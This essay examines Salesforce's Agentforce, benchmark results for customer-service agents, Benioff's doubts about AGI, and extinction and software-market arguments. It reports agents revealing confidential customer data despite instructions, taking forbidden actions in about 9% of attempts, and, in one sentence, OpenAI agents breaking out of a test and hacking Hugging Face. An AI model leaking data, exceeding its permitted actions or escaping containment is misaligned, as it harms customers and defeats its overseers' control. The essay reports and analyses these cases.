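The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58% at the consumer company when the query contained everything it needed. In a second version, a simulated user gave out the details gradually, as real customers do, and no model scored above about 35% at either company. In nine of the 20 Gemini failures the researchers examined, the model had not gathered all the information it needed. Gemini did far better at following a set procedure, scoring at least 83% when it had all the details up front. This gives some support to Salesforce's decision to write procedures down.

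The results on confidentiality were worse. An agent should refuse to disclose another customer's email address or an unpublished price. With ordinary instructions, every model refused less than 3% of the time. After Huang and colleagues added an explicit instruction to refuse, the best refusal rate was 63%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 24% of the time, and its score on ordinary customer questions fell from 39% to 33%.

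These agents had broad access to the records, which a careful business would not give to a customer-facing agent. The experiment is a good argument for protecting data with permissions, because instructing the model to protect it worked so badly and an agent cannot reveal an order it cannot look up. The permissions have to depend on who is asking, though, since the shop's agent needs to see the order for the boots.

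All nine models are now old. In October 2025, *CRMWeaver* (2025) reported that a small model that had started at about 20 on the same test scored 55.6 and 57.1 after training. Those scores roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so specialised training can make up for a large difference in size.

In October 2026, Salesforce researchers published a different test, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), whose scores are not comparable with the older ones. It covers what agents do to the records as well as what they tell the customer. In one case the conversation looked fine, but the agent had processed a $15.50 purchase twice and the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155, so the agent failed. Marking only the replies would have raised the scores of the four systems examined this way by about eleven percentage points.

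Sixteen systems tried 555 tasks and passed between 64% and 84% of them. Customer support, the job Salesforce most often promotes agents for, was the hardest area, with an average of 56% and a best score of 68%. Over three runs, the leading system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 86% of tasks on average but only 78% in all three. The second figure matters more to a business that wants the right refund "every single time".

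The agents were better at staying within limits. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, they avoided everything forbidden in 91% of attempts but completed the whole task correctly in only 67%, so most failures came from leaving work undone or doing it wrongly. A 9% violation rate is still too high for software that handles money, although it includes forbidden actions that the system blocked. Banerjee and colleagues had already given the agents topic-by-topic routing and restricted lists of actions, much like Agentforce's. A business could reduce the errors further by adding its own fixed rules.

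Stronger models do not solve the problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the top score on a separate test of office tasks run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, at 51.1%. Salesforce's own model, Koa, passed 87% of a smaller set of 97 tasks, compared with 91% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on the customer-service tasks, Koa scored 77%, the same as the model Salesforce had started from, while GPT-5.5 scored 92%.

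### Salesforce's own support desk

Benioff's favourite evidence that agents work outside tests is Salesforce's own use of them. He said on a podcast in the summer of 2025 that agents and people had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). He had therefore cut the support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads". Fortune (2025) contrasted this remark with his earlier assurances that AI would not wipe out white-collar jobs.

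Headlines about 4,000 layoffs go beyond what Benioff said. The number is the difference between two round figures for the size of the support department. Salesforce said in Fox Business' *Salesforce cuts 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO says* that support cases had fallen, that it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of people to other work. It is fair to say that there were about 4,000 fewer support jobs, but it is unclear how many people lost their employment.

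The satisfaction scores are encouraging but weak evidence of accuracy. If the agents took the easy questions and people took the hard ones, equal scores might mean the agents did worse than people would have on the same questions. A customer can also be satisfied with a wrong answer until she acts on it. According to Mitchell, one former employee wrote on LinkedIn that Salesforce's AI was "not ready for primetime" and accused Benioff of lying. That is one person's account. Salesforce could settle much of the argument by publishing how often its staff have to correct the agents.

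Agentforce has sold well. Salesforce counted more than 12,500 companies building on it in September 2025 and more than 18,500 adopting or deploying it by the end of that year. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* reported that Agentforce was worth around $1.2 billion a year and still growing. In December, Salesforce reported 7.2 billion tasks for the latest quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). The count includes Salesforce's other AI features as well as its agents, and the company had restated the earlier figure.

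None of these numbers measures reliability. Companies may buy an agent because it is cheap, because their rivals have one or because it comes with software they already use. The number of tasks can rise when agents make mistakes, since a customer who gets a wrong answer asks again. TechRadar also described buyers who were unsure whether their data was ready for agents.

### Benioff's commercial interest

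Benioff's warnings about consumer chatbots help him sell Salesforce's alternative. If parents and legislators come to see ChatGPT and Character.AI as dangerous, a company whose "#1 value" is trust looks better by comparison. Salesforce makes this contrast in its training material, warning that a consumer chatbot without a trust layer might store a customer's data and use it to train models. The company also has a large financial stake in agents. In June 2026, it agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, which makes customer-service agents (Salesforce, 2026).

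Salesforce depends on the same developers that make the consumer products. The model in its worked example comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Salesforce has also invested in Anthropic, and in August 2026 it announced an expanded partnership with Anthropic called Claudeforce, under the slogan "The #1 AI Meets the #1 AI CRM" (Salesforce, 2026). The same day, Benioff described the dependence as mutual, telling investors that the most advanced models "depend on" customer-management software (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). Koa lets Salesforce partly reduce its dependence on outside developers. Chen and colleagues write that businesses often want more control over cost and governance than a single outside provider allows.

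So Benioff cannot consistently argue that the models themselves are unfit for use, and he mostly doesn't. The best defence of his position, which holds regardless of his commercial interest, is that the same model is safer in a business setting. A refund agent has one narrow job, and a teenager is unlikely to spend months confiding in it. Large customers can also negotiate contracts, audit their suppliers and switch to competitors, none of which a child using a chatbot can do.

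But these safeguards protect the business that buys the agent, and the person talking to the agent is usually someone else. The woman with the boots has no contract with Salesforce and will never see an audit. The hospital's patient has far more to lose and is in the same position, because the hospital's lawyers negotiated for the hospital. Salesforce also wants to bring Fin's agents to "companies of all sizes", and the safeguards weaken with smaller customers because a shop with five employees won't carry out audits.

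## Artificial general intelligence: what Benioff doubts and how the events of 2026 bear on it

Benioff wants rules and permissions around language models because he thinks the models are limited on their own. He gave his fullest account of their limits in August 2025 on 20VC, the venture capitalist Harry Stebbings's podcast. Stebbings brought up an interview in which David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI lab, said that fewer than 1,000 people in the world could contribute much to building the most advanced AI. Gizmodo's *Marc Benioff Can't Get Enough of the AI Hype* reports that Benioff scoffed at both the claim and Luan's job title, saying, "AGI head, that sounds like an oxymoron."

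Benioff told the hosts he was "extremely suspect of anybody who uses those initials" and thought "we have all been sold a lot of hypnosis" about what AI was going to do, according to SaaStr, which co-hosted the episode. He described language models as a combination of two finite things, a set of algorithms and a body of data from the internet. *Why Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Isn't Buying the AGI Buzz*, by Morgan and Semjonova, quotes more of the passage, in which he called the models "very cool" but said a model is "not a person, it's not intelligent, it's not conscious", and has no childhood or compassion. He allowed that AGI might happen one day. He also worried that doctors who relied on inaccurate AI were becoming "intellectually lazy". He was still enthusiastic about Salesforce's own agents, which he said were working through a backlog of more than 100 million people who had contacted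 the company over 26 years and never got a call back.

He made a bolder claim in late 2024, when he said on The Wall Street Journal's *Future of Everything* podcast that language models were nearing their upper limits and that the next advances would come from agents.

This and a remark he made to Fortune in September 2026 amount to four claims: companies use the term AGI to sell things, the models of 2025 were less intelligent than people, language models could not improve much further, and AI will not wipe out humanity. A person could accept any one of these and reject the others.

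### "AGI" as a sales term

Benioff had good grounds for suspicion. AI developers were raising billions of dollars on the promise of systems they had not yet built, and because AGI has no agreed definition, it is hard to show that a developer has failed to deliver it. Gizmodo notes that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to define AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a definition that a system could in principle meet through advertising alone. One of the 20VC hosts estimated that AI would have to be worth about $20,000 to $40,000 to employers for each worker to justify the developers' valuations, and companies that need investors to believe such numbers have an obvious reason to talk about AGI.

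But a salesman's forecast can still be right, and Benioff is a salesman too. He had written in TIME, his own magazine, that AI would "fundamentally redefine how humans work, live, and connect". Some people also lose out by taking very powerful AI seriously. Herrera reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 over worries that AI could wipe out humanity. He had no obvious commercial motive for doing so.

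### What the models of 2025 lacked

Benioff was right about the state of the technology in August 2025, and most of the people he was mocking agreed with him. Morgan and Semjonova report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI five to ten years away and Jensen Huang about five. Even Dario Amodei, who gave one of the earliest dates, had suggested 2026. Sam Altman called OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, "generally intelligent" but said it was not AGI because it did not keep learning. Salesforce's researchers had found that summer that the best model they tested failed about two in five office tasks, even when given all the details at the start.

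Benioff's reasons were weaker than his conclusion. AGI is usually defined by what a system can do, so a machine could qualify without being conscious. Chess programs already beat every human player without having a childhood or compassion. His point about finite algorithms and finite data also adds little support, since a human brain is finite too and learns from far less text than a language model does. At the same time, Benioff was claiming that AI did half the work at Salesforce. If software that is "not intelligent" can do that much, whether it deserves the word "intelligent" matters less than he suggested.

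### Whether language models were near their limits

This was a respectable view in late 2024. Developers had already trained their models on much of the text on the internet and had no other source of comparable size. It was also reasonable to expect a system that learns by imitating human writing to level off at about the standard of the best human writing. His alternative, agents, made less sense, because an agent runs on a language model and can't improve much once that model stops improving.

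The results since then count heavily against his view. ARC-AGI-3 tests players on small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer, quotes both scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

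Progress in mathematics bears more directly on Benioff's argument about data. In 2026 AI systems solved famous problems that had been open for decades, and the solutions were not on the internet for them to copy. A model trained on a finite set of data can evidently discover things that the data doesn't contain.

Benioff could reply that these systems are more than language models, and that he had bet on agents all along. Astra gained 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change in the software around it, which fits Salesforce's view that the whole system matters. But the rise from below 1% to 70.3% happened on the standard set-up, so most of the improvement came from the models, and Benioff was wrong to claim that they were nearing their limits.

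### Whether AI could wipe out humanity

Benioff dismissed this fear while walking to a dinner during Dreamforce, in the interview where he also said companies must answer for harm. Coxon had just resigned, and President Trump had called doomsday scenarios exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". Benioff told Herrera that he had not spoken to Trump recently about AI safety.

One argument for his view is that killing everyone would be hard. People live on every continent, some of them far from any computer. An AI would need the ability to do it, a goal that led it to try, and enough time before anyone noticed and switched it off. Companies also wouldn't profit from the end of the world, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote the same day that AI laboratories have a natural incentive to make safe AI.

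Zuckerberg's argument is weaker than it seems. OpenAI had a strong incentive to stop its agents from breaking out of a test and hacking Hugging Face, but the agents still did so in July. Competition also gives each company a reason to move faster than it would like, which is why Altman and Amodei were both asking for a slower pace. The difficulty of killing everyone is reassuring only while AI remains much worse than humans at planning and at finding weaknesses in computer systems. There is less reason now than in 2024 to count on language models running out of room to improve.

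None of this shows that extinction is likely, and nobody has a good way to estimate the odds. But even if it probably won't happen, a small chance of losing everyone is reason to worry and would justify a lot of precaution. If Benioff is right that only the companies know what is going on in their laboratories, he is not well placed to rule out what they might produce. His older warnings about an AI "Hiroshima" are at least compatible with his dismissal of extinction risk, since a disaster can be terrible and still leave most people alive.

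### Two definitions of AGI

One common definition of artificial general intelligence is AI that matches people at most paid work. OpenAI's charter has used a version of it since 2018, although Gizmodo describes the $100 billion figure as the company's only official definition. Read literally, the definition is demanding, because much paid work is physical and a language model can't cut hair or mend a boiler. Most people who use it have computer work in mind, but the systems of late 2026 fall short even there. They beat experts at some of the most difficult intellectual work but are still unreliable at handling returns. The best system in Salesforce's October test failed about a third of the customer-support tasks. People would fail some of them too, but that failure rate would be worrying in a support worker.

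Another definition of AGI is AI that learns new tasks as efficiently as people do. François Chollet, who devised the original ARC test, has long argued that intelligence is this efficiency at learning, and that knowledge and practised skill are poor substitutes for it. AGI looks much closer by this standard. Astra solved every unfamiliar game on the adapted set-up, but still did worse than people on the standard one.

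Learning a short game quickly still doesn't show that a model can learn a job. A new employee at a support desk keeps improving for months, and Altman said GPT-5 lacked this kind of learning. A model can pick up a game quickly partly because it has already trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. If that training counts as part of learning the game, the model learns far less efficiently than a child.

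Benioff's statement that AGI "isn't the state of technology today" was true under either definition when he made it. By December 2026 it was still true under the definition based on paid work, but open to serious dispute under the one based on learning.

### From AIforce to SIForce

On Friday 9 October 2026, Benioff wrote on X, "The era of Super Intelligence is here. AIForce is officially SIForce." Salesforce had launched AIForce 24 days earlier at Dreamforce. *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) describes it as an interface layer connecting a company's data and workflows to AI tools. Superintelligence is more advanced than AGI, so on a literal reading Benioff had gone in fourteen months from doubting that AGI was close to announcing something beyond it.

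The literal reading of Benioff's post is probably wrong. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and on websites. According to *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (The News International, 2026), the order was titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Benioff's post closely echoes. The order did not bind private companies. But *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce after Trump's push* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 8 October, the day before Benioff's post, Trump wrote that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". Elon Musk had already promised to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI.

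Trump complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The relabelling also had a commercial motive. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, writes that political and business leaders feared a public backlash against AI and data centres and hoped a new label would help. Some companies told Lawler they would use "SI" when dealing with the president and the federal government. One source compared the relabelling to renaming the Gulf of Mexico. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% thought "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

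Trump uses the new phrase as another name for AI, so Benioff's post amounts to an announcement that the era of AI is here, which he had been saying for years. Salesforce sells to the federal government and had an obvious reason to go along with the new phrase. It also changes product names readily. *Salesforce drops 'Agentforce' from product names* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had removed "Agentforce" from the names of several leading products just before Dreamforce, and that Sales Cloud had its old name back.

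So the renaming is very weak evidence that Benioff changed his mind. A statement of which abilities had persuaded him would be better evidence. By October he could have made a good case from the year's results, but no such explanation has been widely reported. According to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026), he told analysts on the 2 December earnings call about accelerating use of "our AI products", so he was evidently still using the old term with investors. Still, putting the initials SI on a product is a little inconsistent with his suspicion of the term AGI.

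### Whether general AI would replace business software

Investors have a more immediate worry, that AI will make companies like Salesforce unnecessary. A sales manager who wants to know which deals are slipping opens Salesforce, runs a report and updates some records. If an agent can do all that when she asks, she may never open Salesforce again, and her employer may question paying for her seat. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that investors feared agents such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Frontier would make business software "invisible", and that shares in nearly every listed company that sells it had fallen. Some also expected businesses to write their own replacements with AI coding tools. IBM's shares fell more than 13% on the day Anthropic enabled its coding tool to modernise old mainframe programs.

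The industry calls this the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service. Benioff has argued against it since at least the 20VC interview, where he dismissed as "crazy talk" the prediction that applications would shrink to "just CRUD databases", which simply hold records for other software to create, read, update and delete. In December 2025 he told investors that the threat from language models was a "false narrative", according to CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*. "This is not our first SaaSpocalypse," he said in a February call covered by CRN's *Salesforce Q4 Earnings*, and he put another $50 billion towards buying back Salesforce shares, which had fallen in price.

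His main reply is that the models depend on software like his. A language model may contain a great deal of information about contract law, but not what a particular firm promised a customer in March or who is allowed to approve a discount. Salesforce holds those records, along with the permissions and procedures that govern their use. Desiree Motamedi, its chief product marketing officer, made the same point in December when she said that the controls a company has already set up carry over to ChatGPTforce, a plugin that connects ChatGPT to Salesforce.

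This is a good argument about the present, because Salesforce's business is not dying. Millward reports that in August Benioff said outside agents' use of Salesforce had grown sixfold, and that nine of the top ten AI companies had more than quintupled their spending on it. In December he reported quarterly revenue up 13%. The company still expected to grow in the next quarter, though its shares fell by more than a tenth after it forecast a slower rate of 8% to 10%.

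The sixfold growth is less comforting than Benioff makes it sound, because the worried investors predicted that agents would use Salesforce in place of people. They doubt that Salesforce will be paid as well for it. TechBriefly (2026) describes two competing views, from that February, of how business software will be arranged. In Salesforce's view, business applications sit on top of interchangeable models. In OpenAI's, its own agents sit on top and the applications underneath supply data. When a salesperson asks ChatGPT to update her pipeline and Salesforce does so in the background, the arrangement looks more like the one OpenAI describes.

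Models that need a company's data also don't necessarily need Salesforce, because the records belong to the customers. Customers mostly stay because moving years of data and rebuilding every workflow elsewhere is slow and expensive. A sufficiently general AI would make switching cheap. It could copy the records, infer the rules from how staff had applied them, and write replacement software to suit the firm. Current sales figures can't show whether this will happen, since they reflect what today's AI can do.

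Benioff therefore has a financial stake in how capable AI becomes. Salesforce does best if AI is good enough to answer customers and chase sales leads but still needs Salesforce's software to do it. An AI that could build and run the software itself would hurt the company, though its investment in Anthropic might offset some of the loss. On 20VC he described AI as able to do the work of thousands of support staff but nowhere near general intelligence, which is the range most profitable for Salesforce. He may have believed this, and in August 2025 he was mostly right. But his advice to listeners to be suspicious of people with something to sell when they talk about AGI also applies to him.
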